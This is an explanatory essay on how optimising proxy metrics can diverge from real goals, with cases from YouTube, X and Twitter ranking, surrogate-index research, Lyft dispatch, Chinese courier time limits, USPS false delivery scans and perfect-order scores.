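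After the switch, views and total viewing time fell at first, even though the average time spent on each video rose from 3.39 minutes in January 2012 to 3.95 minutes later that year, according to Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*. For total time to fall while time per video rose by 17%, the number of views must have dropped by more than 14%. This weakens the argument that YouTube was only after quick revenue. The fall was temporary, and Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports the company's claim that watch time then grew by 50% a year. That growth is weak evidence of viewer satisfaction, because the system was designed to raise watch time.

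Ranking by watch time favors longer videos. Suppose two videos explain how to fix a dripping tap, one in two minutes and the other in ten. If people watch both to the end, the longer one earns five times as much credit for the same help. According to Tubefilter (2021), YouTube acknowledged to video makers that viewers may also get what they need from a small part of a video. The company said its system might give more weight to watch time for one viewer and to the share of the video watched for another.

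YouTube has since begun asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". In 2019, it also began using models trained on the judgements of outside evaluators to limit recommendations of borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules. YouTube says this cut the time Americans spent watching such videos by 70% that year, counting only views that came through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. People had evidently been watching a good deal of material that the company didn't want to promote.

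Research on short videos suggests that engagement scores may often ignore quality rather than select against it. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, had a language model grade about 150,000 videos on how deeply they explained their subject. They tested 13 recommendation algorithms and found that the recommended videos were only marginally deeper than a random selection. They call this a preference for shallow videos, but a result so close to random fits better with algorithms that ignore depth. The grades were based only on text, and the study counted videos without enough text as having no depth.

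### Facebook, replies and arguments

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts likely to start "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends in the comments. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Facebook aimed to replace passive viewing with something people valued more, and a comment takes more effort than a click.

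People also comment when they are angry. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about political opponents were substantially more likely to be shared, an effect much stronger than that of emotional language. They also cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that Facebook's own researchers warned in 2018 that its algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". That warning doesn't distinguish the effect of the new weights from the effect the feed already had.

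Facebook has responded to such criticism by saying that political division in the United States was growing long before social media existed. This is true, but the feed could still have made it worse. Researchers later ran an experiment on Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. This gives the company some support, but an experiment on individual users can't show whether a ranking formula changes what everyone chooses to post.

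Epstein and colleagues provide more direct evidence about replies. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, asked about their personal values, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts they could have seen. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts that the algorithm promoted from among these tended not to, with a correlation of −0.15. The values expressed in posts that people liked, reposted or replied to varied too:

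| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Replies were the worst guide to what people valued, yet X had weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people reply to posts they object to and the algorithm then shows them more such posts, though they say this still needs a causal test. Only about 65 of the recorded actions (6.8%) were replies, so the figures for replies are much less certain than the others.

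By August 2026, X counted a reply as worth ten likes. X has also started to label posts that push people to reply. According to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X's published code contains a rule that gives these posts no credit for predicted replies, but one switch isn't public, so the rule may not be active yet. If X labelled the provocative remark in the earlier example this way, the rule would lower its score from 0.142 to −0.108.

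Ranking is only one cause of the problem. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed more than 10 million posts on seven platforms. When the same person shared news from both higher- and lower-quality sources, the posts from lower-quality sources consistently drew more engagement. Any formula that learns from engagement will start with that bias unless the designer corrects for it.

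### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of what users engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed.

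Each participant then saw both sets mixed together in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. This design allows for people's choice of whom to follow, because both sets reflect it to some extent. The table gives the effect of engagement ranking compared with the most recent tweets, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
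| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's or author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Engagement ranking served people slightly better overall but worse on politics. Readers reported feeling both angrier and happier after reading the tweets it selected. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. By that measure it was clearly better, but time spent could not have revealed the problem with political tweets.

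Milli and colleagues also simulated a ranking based on what people wanted to see. For each person, they gave each of roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then selected the top ten. The selected tweets contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan material, and more happiness, than those chosen by engagement ranking.

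The drawback was that people mostly chose to hear less from the other side, and nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The new ranking made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side, so adding a second measure seems to help.

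The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected. A platform with more posts to choose from might find civil ones from political opponents that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they judged every tweet instead of scrolling past most of them.

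There is still little field evidence on the effects of changing the objective. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and others that moved posts that were highly hostile towards political opponents further down people's Twitter feeds. People liked and shared posts as much as before. This suggests that a platform could reduce such material without losing likes or shares, but it doesn't show what would happen to advertising revenue or to time spent on the site over several years.

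### The case for measuring behaviour

Surveys also have serious weaknesses. Suppose one view in 1,000 leads to a rating. A video with 20,000 views would then have 20 ratings, and if half of them were favourable, the true share could plausibly lie between 28% and 72%. Most videos would have no ratings. People who answer may also differ from those who don't, and some will give the answer they think sounds best. YouTube fills the gaps with a model that predicts how each viewer would have rated a video, but the prediction is another proxy, and optimisation can exploit its errors.

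Behavioural data is much more plentiful than survey responses, and because it records what people do, it can reveal interests they would never mention in a survey. It is also hard to fake in bulk. Faking 1,000 complete views of a ten-minute video would take 167 hours of playback, spread over enough accounts to avoid suspicion. Asking a few dozen supporters to submit favourable ratings would be much easier if the platform let anyone rate a video. But a post can attract replies without fake accounts by provoking real people, which was the main problem in the evidence from X.

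Ranking systems can combine engagement measures with survey answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Milli and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day on which 18 experts, including staff from seven major platforms, compared what their companies had learned. They agreed that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can make people more likely to keep using a service. Surveys can also reveal problems that behaviour doesn't show clearly. For example, viewers told YouTube that they saw the same recommendations too often, and the company tested a limit on repeats, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*.

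Engagement still has the most influence on most feeds, partly because survey answers are scarce and partly because advertising pays for the service. A company may lose money if it adopts a ranking that people say they prefer but that makes them spend less time on the site.

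## Choosing a quick measure that predicts a slow outcome

A company may be willing to accept less viewing this month in return for more visits next year, but it has to choose between two ranking formulas this week, before it can count those visits. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, reports that large platforms each run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and that a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

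Some outcomes arrive in time but are too noisy to guide decisions. Suppose half of a service's users return within a month. An experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 51%, and about 3.9 million to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 50.1%. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) reports that most changes to a recommendation algorithm have very small effects on whether subscribers stay. Designers therefore often use a surrogate, a quickly observed measure that predicts the slow outcome.

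A surrogate has to be sensitive, meaning that it moves enough for an experiment to detect, and it has to move in the same direction as the outcome when the designer changes the system. These two properties tend to conflict. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, compared 70 quick measures across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. The measures that moved most often were generally the least related to the long-term outcome. An early reading of the outcome itself was the most closely related and the least sensitive.

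### More clicks, fewer return visits

Suppose a news site tests two headlines for the same article, each on 1,000 people. Readers who click and are satisfied with the article make an average of half an extra return visit each, while those who are disappointed make none.

| | Old headline | New headline |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 120 |
| Satisfied reads | 60 | 50 |
| Extra return visits | 30 | 25 |
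| Extra return visits per click | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The site's records show that people who click more return more often, by 0.3 visits per click. An analyst who relied on this would expect the 20 extra clicks to bring six more return visits, but the new headline brings five fewer. Rechecking the correlation after the change wouldn't reveal the mistake, because people who click more still return more often under the new headline.

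The correlation compares different people who saw the same headline, but the site needs to know what happens when it changes the headline for everyone. People with plenty of spare time may both click more and return more, which would strengthen the correlation even if clicking had no effect on returning.

In what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, even though a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a heart drug that won approval because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. In a later trial, 755 heart attack survivors received one of two such drugs and 743 received a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial after an average of ten months because the death rate was 2.5 times as high among those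 taking the drugs, as Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) recount in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*.

In 1989, Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate. Once you know someone's surrogate value, knowing whether they received the treatment should tell you nothing more about their outcome. In this example, the headline affects return visits only through satisfied reads, so satisfied reads meet the condition. Clicks don't, because a click on the new headline predicts fewer return visits than a click on the old one.

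Checking the condition requires data on the treatment, surrogate and outcome for the same people, which designers who need a surrogate usually lack. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three questions that Tyler VanderWeele suggested for judging the risk. Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Could another factor explain why the surrogate and outcome are correlated? Could the treatment change the surrogate in one group while the surrogate affects the outcome only in another?

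Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, but they named changes to content quality as an exception. When Facebook turned off several quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month and less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, then rose above that of the comparison group after three months. Reversals are therefore most likely when a designer is trading quality against a quick gain.

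### The surrogate index

One way to make Prentice's condition more plausible is to use several quick measures together. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them according to how well they predict the outcome. The method needs two sets of data. One is an experiment that records who received the treatment and their early results. The other contains the same early results along with the slow outcome, and needn't include the treatment. The calculation has three steps:

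1. In the second dataset, fit a formula that predicts the slow outcome from the early results and people's background characteristics.
2. Apply the formula to everyone in the experiment. Each person's predicted outcome is their surrogate index.
3. Subtract the untreated group's average index from the treated group's.

The answer is an estimate of the treatment's long-term effect. It is correct if the experiment assigned treatment fairly, the early results meet Prentice's condition, and the same early results predict the same outcome in both datasets. The last assumption, called comparability, would fail if the site in the headline example fitted its formula to honest headlines and then applied it to misleading ones. Athey and colleagues give a similar example with clickbait advertisements, and suggest that measuring time spent on the seller's website as well as clicks would probably reduce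 the error.

Researchers tested the index on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of records. They treated Riverside County as the experiment, hid its later results, and learned the formula from 13,725 people in three other places. Over nine years, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The index estimated 6.1 points from only the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's effect faded.

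Using more quarters barely changed the estimate, which suggests that the match wasn't a fluke. But the estimate from one quarter was only 1.1 points, and someone without the later results couldn't have known how many quarters were enough. The method also depends heavily on Prentice's condition. Without assuming it, the six quarters of data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

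On online platforms, unrecorded factors such as spare time can affect both early activity and later loyalty. When they do, the index tends to overestimate long-term effects and can get their sign wrong, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024).

A biased index can still lead to good decisions. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked whether 14 days of data would have led Netflix to the same conclusions as 63 days. They report agreement in about 95% of cases. That seems slightly too high, since the 14-day and 63-day results differed by 7.5 percentage points in how often they showed a significant effect. Agreement is also easier to reach when most changes have no detectable effect.

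The results for changes worth launching are more informative. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also looked beneficial after 63 days, and none looked significantly harmful. The index identified 65% of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the longer tests. Netflix would therefore need about 53% more experiments to make the same gains, but two-week tests could make room for up to four times as many. This was a fairly easy test of the index, because the surrogate was an early measurement of the outcome and the 63-day average included the first 14 days.

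The surrogate index can also serve as an objective function. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for targeting customers by the revenue they produced over 18 months. Rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Rules that maximised a surrogate index performed about as well as rules based on the full 18 months, though Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had little statistical power.

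### Learning from past experiments

A company with many completed experiments can ask directly which quick measures moved with the outcome when it changed something. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine sensitivity and direction in one formula:

quality = *r* ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ effect variance)

Here *r* is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the quick measure and the true effects on the outcome. The noise variance measures random error within one experiment, and the effect variance measures how much the true effects differ between experiments.

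The best surrogate depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose measure A has an *r* of 0.9 but eight times as much noise variance as effect variance, while measure B has an *r* of 0.5 and equal noise and effect variances. A's quality is 0.30 and B's is 0.35, so B is better. With ten times as many people, the noise variance falls to a tenth. A's quality rises to 0.67 and B's to 0.48, so A is better.

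The method uses the size of the new experiment and each past experiment's measured effects on the quick measures and the outcome, with estimates of their noise. A statistical model first separates true effects from chance, because a treatment group that happens to contain more active people will score higher on both clicks and return visits even if the treatment does nothing. An optimiser then finds the weights, specific to the new experiment, that give the combined measure the highest quality.

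Tripuraneni and colleagues tested the method on 307 experiments, using some to choose the weights and others to check them. The combined measure had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier way of choosing weights and 0.258 for the best single measure. By their formula, a quality of 0.302 means that the surrogate and the true effect have the same sign in only about 60% of experiments, so even a carefully chosen surrogate can be weak. These mismatches matter less than the percentage suggests, because many of the effects are tiny and companies usually act only on clear results.

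Zito and colleagues measure sensitivity and direction separately, using past experiments that ran long enough to show the outcome. For any set of weights on the quick measures, they calculate how often the combined measure changed significantly (sensitivity) and how closely it correlated with the outcome (direction). They then discard every set of weights that another set beats on both counts. Among the remaining sets, known as a Pareto front, more sensitivity always means less correlation, and people choose one set from these.

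They built their measure from about 300 experiments, using daily active users in the last week of each as the outcome. They then checked it on more than 500 experiments over the next six months. It detected changes 8.5 times as often as an early reading of daily active users did. When the long-term outcome changed significantly, the new measure did too 72% of the time, compared with 40% for the early reading. It never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the outcome, although it did in under 1% of experiments in other analyses. Unlike Tripuraneni and colleagues, they didn't remove the correlation that comes from shared noise, so their measure may track the outcome less closely than it appears to.

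Both methods assume that future experiments will resemble past ones. Workshop participants preferred surrogates learned from experiments to those learned from ordinary user records, but many companies have run too few long experiments to learn a surrogate this way. The participants also found that it is often hard to find a surrogate that works better than an early reading of the outcome. Chou proposes averaging a surrogate with the outcome itself and giving the outcome more weight in larger experiments, which can measure it more accurately.

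### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Pinterest used surrogates to train its ranking models as well as to judge experiments. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) began with people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The team trained a model to use a single day's behaviour to predict who would do so, and used the model to rank hundreds of possible signals.

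The way the team counted behaviour made a large difference. When they divided clicks by the number of posts a person had seen and subtracted that person's usual rate, clicks changed from an apparent good sign to a bad one. Light browsing across many subjects also became a bad sign, while saving posts and following a chain of related posts remained good signs. These are correlations, so the team used them only to decide what to test.

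The team built rewards for long chains of saves and downloads and for interest in unfamiliar subjects. It also added one negative signal, the "shallow closeup", in which someone opens a post, closes it almost at once and does nothing useful afterwards. The ranking model predicts shallow closeups, and the prediction enters the weighted sum with a negative weight. To reward interest in unfamiliar subjects, the team instead doubled the weight of training examples in which someone engaged with a post unlike their usual interests.

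In the first online test, a closeup counted as shallow if it lasted under one second. Overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less frequent users were becoming less active and less likely to return. The team cut their threshold to half a second and ran another test for a month:

| Reward on the home feed | Successful sessions | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|
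| Long chains (downloads and screenshots) | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for shallow closeups, after the correction | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Unfamiliar subjects | +0.10% | +0.15% |

The number of people active each week rose by about 0.1% with a version of the first reward based on saves. This is the most direct evidence of better retention, but the home-feed tests lasted only a few weeks. "Successful sessions" is a weak measure because a session counts if it includes any one of several actions, so just opening a post for a quick look could be enough.

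### Separating a title's quality from its placement

A quick measure can also mislead because the ranking model affects it. If a new model puts a good film at the bottom of the screen, few people will click on it, and the film will look worse than it is. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix tries to separate a title's appeal from the effect of its placement. Part of the system chooses what to show partly at random and records the probability of each choice. The researchers then give more weight to results from less likely choices, so a click on a title that had a one in ten chance of being shown counts ten times.

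They then estimate how much engagement Netflix would lose if it removed a title and the system showed the next-best one instead. For systems with several stages of selection, they calculate

contribution = gain over the replacement × share of cases in which the title is eligible

Suppose 10% of people click on a popular comedy, and 9% would click on its replacement. A documentary gets 6%, and its replacement would get 2%. Among people eligible to see each title, the comedy adds one percentage point and the documentary adds four. But if the comedy is eligible for 80% of people and the documentary for 10%, the comedy adds 0.8 points overall and the documentary adds 0.4.

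Netflix compared these estimates with 11 experiments in which it had removed rows of titles from people's home pages. The estimates explained 82% of the variation in the actual loss of engagement. In another case, one title's estimated contribution suddenly fell while those of similar titles stayed stable. The drop led engineers to a fault in how the system credited positive responses to that title.

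The method corrects for placement, but it doesn't measure whether the response it counts is valuable. If Netflix used it with clicks, a misleading title would score highly if it drew clicks that no other title could replace.

### Why optimisation calls for a new test

A surrogate chosen from past experiments is still a proxy, so its link to the outcome can break once a team has to raise the surrogate. One participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave the example of a company that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise but may no longer predict activity on day 60, which is the causal failure described earlier.

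In the headline example, the average effect of extra clicks on return visits can change from positive to negative. Suppose better articles bring 0.3 return visits per extra click, while misleading headlines lose 0.25. If misleading headlines supply 5% of the extra clicks, each extra click still brings 0.27 return visits on average, and clicks look like a sound surrogate. Misleading headlines are easier to produce than better articles, so a team judged on clicks will tend to use more of them. Once they supply more than about 55% of the extra clicks, raising clicks reduces return visits.

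Zito and colleagues therefore recalculate their weights every five to six months. They also recommend a holdback, a random group of users who receive none of the changes launched based on the surrogate. A holdback makes small effects easier to detect because it measures their combined effect. If the monthly return rate started at 50% and 20 changes each raised it by 0.1 percentage points, the total effect would be two points, which could be detected with about 10,000 people in each group.

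Companies also need to continue some experiments that look bad. They usually stop these early, so they have much less evidence on whether a surrogate correctly predicts harm than on whether it correctly predicts benefit.

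## Delivery, dispatch and routing systems

A food delivery company learns within the hour whether a meal arrived, so it needs surrogate metrics less than a video site does. It still has to decide which courier takes each order, the sequence of the courier's stops, and what arrival time to promise the customer.

Suppose a courier collects two meals from one restaurant. One customer lives 5 minutes away, the other 12, and the ride between them takes 10. Going to the nearer customer first delivers the meals after 5 and 15 minutes. Going to the farther one first delivers them after 12 and 22. If the company promises both meals within 12 minutes, either sequence delivers one on time, although the first is clearly better. If the company promises 15 minutes instead, the first sequence's on-time share rises from 50% to 100%, even though the delivery times haven't changed.

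### What Lyft's dispatch system maximises

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes the objective function that Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, introduced in 2021 to match drivers with passengers. Always sending the nearest driver can waste time. In the paper's example, one passenger is 2 minutes from driver B and 3 from driver A. A moment later a second passenger appears, 5 minutes from B and 10 from A. If B has already gone to the first passenger, A must take the second, and the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. Swapping the drivers would cut the total to 8. Lyft therefore collects requests for a few seconds and matches them together.

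The nearest-driver rule does the most harm when drivers are scarce, because the nearest one may be far away. Long pickups then keep drivers busy, leaving even fewer free for the next passenger.

Lyft's program gives every possible pairing a weight and chooses the set of pairings with the highest total. Leaving out some details, the weight is

expected fare + (1 − *p*) × (value of the driver's destination − value of the driver's present position)

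The value of a position is what an average driver there would earn over the next few hours, with later earnings counting for less. The program updates these values continuously. The chance that the trip gets cancelled is *p*.

Suppose a driver's present position is worth $100. A $20 trip to a suburb worth $75 has a weight of −$5, while a $12 trip to a busy district worth $98 has a weight of $10, so the second trip ranks higher despite its lower fare. A 20% chance of cancellation would cut its weight to $8.

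The formula has no separate term for lateness. A distant pickup counts against a pairing because it uses the driver's time, and also through *p* if passengers tend to cancel long waits. If a passenger waits patiently, only the driver's lost minutes count. By this formula alone, the system would also leave the passenger bound for the suburb waiting instead of making that match.

Lyft tested the new system by switching it on and off for whole regions, and reversed the schedule in the second week so that each hour of the week was covered under both systems. Assigning passengers to two random groups wouldn't have worked because both groups would have shared the same drivers. If the new system spread drivers better around a city, the comparison group would have benefited too. Most effects took two or three hours to settle, so the team needed blocks of more than four hours and discarded the data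 around each switch.

With the new system, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%. Passenger cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of completed rides rated five stars rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

Ratings rose even though they weren't part of the reward, which is some evidence that the system didn't earn more by treating passengers worse. The likely reason is that the old system wasted drivers' time, which hurt everyone. But only people who completed a ride could rate it, and an average could hide worse service on unprofitable trips. Azagirre and colleagues also say waits became shorter, though waiting time isn't among the four results they present in a table.

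### Couriers' time limits in China

Until recently, the Chinese food-delivery platforms Meituan and Ele.me (since renamed Taobao Flash Sale) fined couriers who missed a time limit set by the platform's software. One courier told Seow and Zhang (2021), reporters for the news agency AFP, that the limit included the time the restaurant took to prepare the food, so a slow kitchen could cost him money. The limits could also shrink when the software detected that earlier trips had been faster, according to Cooperativa's *China entrega nuevas normas a repartidores y reordena el trabajo en plataformas* (2026).

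Limits that adjust in this way can end up requiring couriers to break the law. Suppose a trip takes 28 minutes of riding plus 4 minutes at red lights, and the limit is 30 minutes. A courier who stops at every red light arrives two minutes late, so a courier may run half of them to arrive on time, and the platform then records a 30-minute trip. Software that learns from such records has no data showing that the trip lawfully takes 32 minutes. If fear of a fine makes couriers go even faster, the software may use their times to cut the limit again.

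Couriers have described this pressure for years. One told Seow and Zhang that many couriers felt the limits put their lives at risk. Another told China Daily that he used to carry up to 12 orders at a time and sometimes risked traffic violations to deliver them. His platform now allows him six or seven. These are individual accounts, several from state media, and they can't show how many accidents the limits caused or how many the later changes have prevented.

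Meituan promised in December 2024 to phase out fines for late deliveries, after regulators began a campaign against the misuse of algorithms (Jiang, *Meituan to end late delivery penalty amid regulatory crackdown on algorithm misuse*). It had already replaced fines with points for one class of courier in 80 cities (TechNode, *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties*, 2024). Ele.me also agreed with its couriers in September 2025 to phase out penalties for lateness (Sixth Tone, *Never Too Late*).

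In 2026, the Chinese government and the Communist Party issued guidelines that cover all platform work. Cooperativa reports that platforms must review their delivery times and how they assign orders, and must log workers out after a certain number of hours. Workers also gain the right to know, and help write, the rules that set their pay, routes and ratings.

On 26 November 2026, China's national trade union federation announced that Meituan and Taobao had abolished late fines. Couriers still lose points for lateness. According to City News Service's *Delivery Fines End at Meituan and Taobao, but Points Still Pressure Riders*, Taobao couriers who lose points get longer and less desirable trips, while Meituan couriers whose points fall too low have to take training or stop accepting orders for a time. A points system at least spares a courier who is rarely late from losing money because one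 restaurant was slow.

After the fines ended in some trial cities, the late rate rose by only about 0.8% and complaints fell by 12%, according to 中国宁波网's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026), a news report from Ningbo. The report doesn't give a source for the figures or make clear whether 0.8% means percentage points. If they are right, the fines had improved punctuality very little beyond what points could achieve.

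Another change is to record the time a courier spends at red lights and add it to the limit. A delivery app has done this in parts of Suzhou since late July 2026, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). Three platforms promised in August to try it in parts of Beijing. In the example above, the trip would count as 28 minutes whether or not the courier stopped, so running a light would no longer help to meet the limit. But a courier paid per delivery would still reach the next order sooner by running it.

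Xinhua also reports that platforms now excuse delays caused by extreme weather and show customers an arrival window instead of an exact time. Some delays had little to do with riding speed. A courier in Tianjin said it took at least 20 minutes to walk in and back at housing compounds that kept scooters out. The city has introduced a digital system that checks couriers' identities and lets them ride in.

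### Parcels marked as delivered

A courier can also meet a time limit by recording a delivery that hasn't happened. The US Postal Service times a package from acceptance to the first delivery attempt. The carrier ends the timing with a "stop-the-clock" scan, which may record either a delivery or an attempt that failed, for example because the mailbox was blocked. A false scan of either kind can make a late package appear on time.

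For USPS Office of Inspector General's *Package Delivery Scanning* (2017), auditors looked at more than 2 billion scans from the second half of 2016. They singled out 25.5 million delivery scans made between 7 p.m. and the time carriers set out the next morning:

| Location of the scan | Number |
|---|---|
| Away from the post office (accepted as valid) | 15.3 million |
| Inside the post office (improper) | 1.9 million |
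| Unknown | 8.3 million |

The improper scans were only about 0.1% of the total. But the auditors didn't examine scans made during delivery hours, so a carrier who marked a package as delivered from several streets away wouldn't appear in the count. Managers objected that there are good reasons to scan some packages inside, such as those held for a customer on holiday. The auditors replied that they had excluded these.

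Visits to 12 post offices revealed some of the reasons. An end-of-day report listed every package that had gone out without a stop-the-clock scan. At seven offices, staff entered scans for undelivered packages on the list. Supervisors could have used a "delivery delay" code, which notified the customer and left the clock running, but at six offices they didn't. Some didn't know about the code, and officials in one district thought it would encourage carriers to leave packages undelivered.

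The performance score also discouraged accurate records. When a scanner broke, the carrier was supposed to enter the package number and true delivery time later by hand. Managers' reports counted each of these entries as a failure. So carriers photographed the barcodes with their own phones and scanned the photographs back at the office, which recorded the wrong time and place. Many of these packages had arrived, so an improper scan doesn't always mean a missing parcel. The Postal Service had suspended the end-of-day report by September 2017.

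The problem has continued. Carriers made about 1.1 million stop-the-clock scans at their own post offices in February 2025, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Field Operations Service Review* (2025). That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, which covered only certain hours. Audits seem to help, since 58 of 72 offices had fewer improper scans than before the auditors' last visit. But offices chosen for poor results might have improved anyway.

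At one Miami station, staff scanned 2,694 packages inside the building in the last three months of 2022 and marked 97% of them as delivered, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Mail Delivery, Customer Service, and Property Conditions Review Allapattah Station, Miami, FL* (2023). In Suffolk, Virginia, auditors counted 251 scans more than 1,000 feet from the address and found one package marked as delivered 3.6 miles away, according to WTKR's *Over 26k mail delays at Suffolk Post Office, audit finds*.

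Auditors also check the tracking history of packages that are still in the building. The figures below come from the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Sherman Oaks Branch, Sherman Oaks, CA* (2025), WMAR's *Missing keys, delayed mail, and inaccurate scans*, and WTVF's *Audit finds over 5K delayed mailpieces, improper package scans*.

| Place and date | Packages checked | Scanning or handling problems | With a "delivered" scan |
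|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Oaks, August 2025 | 30 | 15 | 11 |
| Baltimore (four offices), April 2026 | 97 | 22 | 5 |
| Nashville, July 2026 | 30 | 21 | 13 |

These rates are weak evidence of how the country as a whole performs, because auditors often choose offices that have drawn complaints. Some of the errors also look more like habit than gaming. Eight of the Sherman Oaks packages had a "delivered" scan followed by a scan showing that the office was holding them for the customer. Managers there said carriers had been told to scan packages this way.

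Figures that offices report about themselves are even less reliable. In early 2025, auditors found 133,863 pieces of delayed mail at 20 offices, which had reported 28% of them. At four Virginia offices in February 2026, auditors found 91,651 delayed pieces, and managers had reported 6,848, or 7%, according to USPS Office of Inspector General's *Virginia District* (2026). Managers often blamed a lack of time or said they didn't know the rules, but an office that reported no delayed mail looked punctual to its superiors whatever the reason.

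### Orders that count only if everything is right

Many suppliers combine speed and quality in an all-or-nothing score. "On time in full" counts an order only if it arrives by the agreed time with every item in the right quantity. The "perfect order" measure usually also requires undamaged goods and correct paperwork, so it works like a quality gate with several tests.

If each of an order's four parts goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others, 81% of orders (0.95⁴) are perfect. A company that reported the four parts separately could show 95% on each, even though 19% of its customers' orders had something wrong.

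The combined figure doesn't show how the mistakes are spread. Suppose a company makes 20 mistakes on 100 orders, five in each of the four parts. If the mistakes fall on 20 different orders, 80% of orders are perfect. That rises to 95% if they all fall on the same five orders, even though those five customers each received a late, incomplete and damaged delivery with the wrong invoice. Once one part of an order has failed, the score gives the company no incentive to get the others right, just as an on-time share gives no incentive to finish a late job.

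The score also weights all failures equally. Raising the share of orders with correct paperwork from 95% to 99% lifts the score by 3.4 points, as does the same improvement in the share that arrive undamaged. If paperwork is cheaper to fix, the company will fix it first, even if its customers care far more about breakages.

Large orders are harder to get perfect. If each item is available 99% of the time, a 50-item order is complete only 61% of the time, while a five-item order is complete 95% of the time. A warehouse can therefore raise its score by serving small orders first or by splitting large ones, which may not help a customer who needs all 50 items together.

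A combined score also has all the weaknesses of its parts. A false delivery scan can make a late order count as on time, and promising a later date makes on-time delivery easier. Reporting the parts alongside the total, and how late the late orders were, would expose some of these problems.

### Scoring a route planner over time

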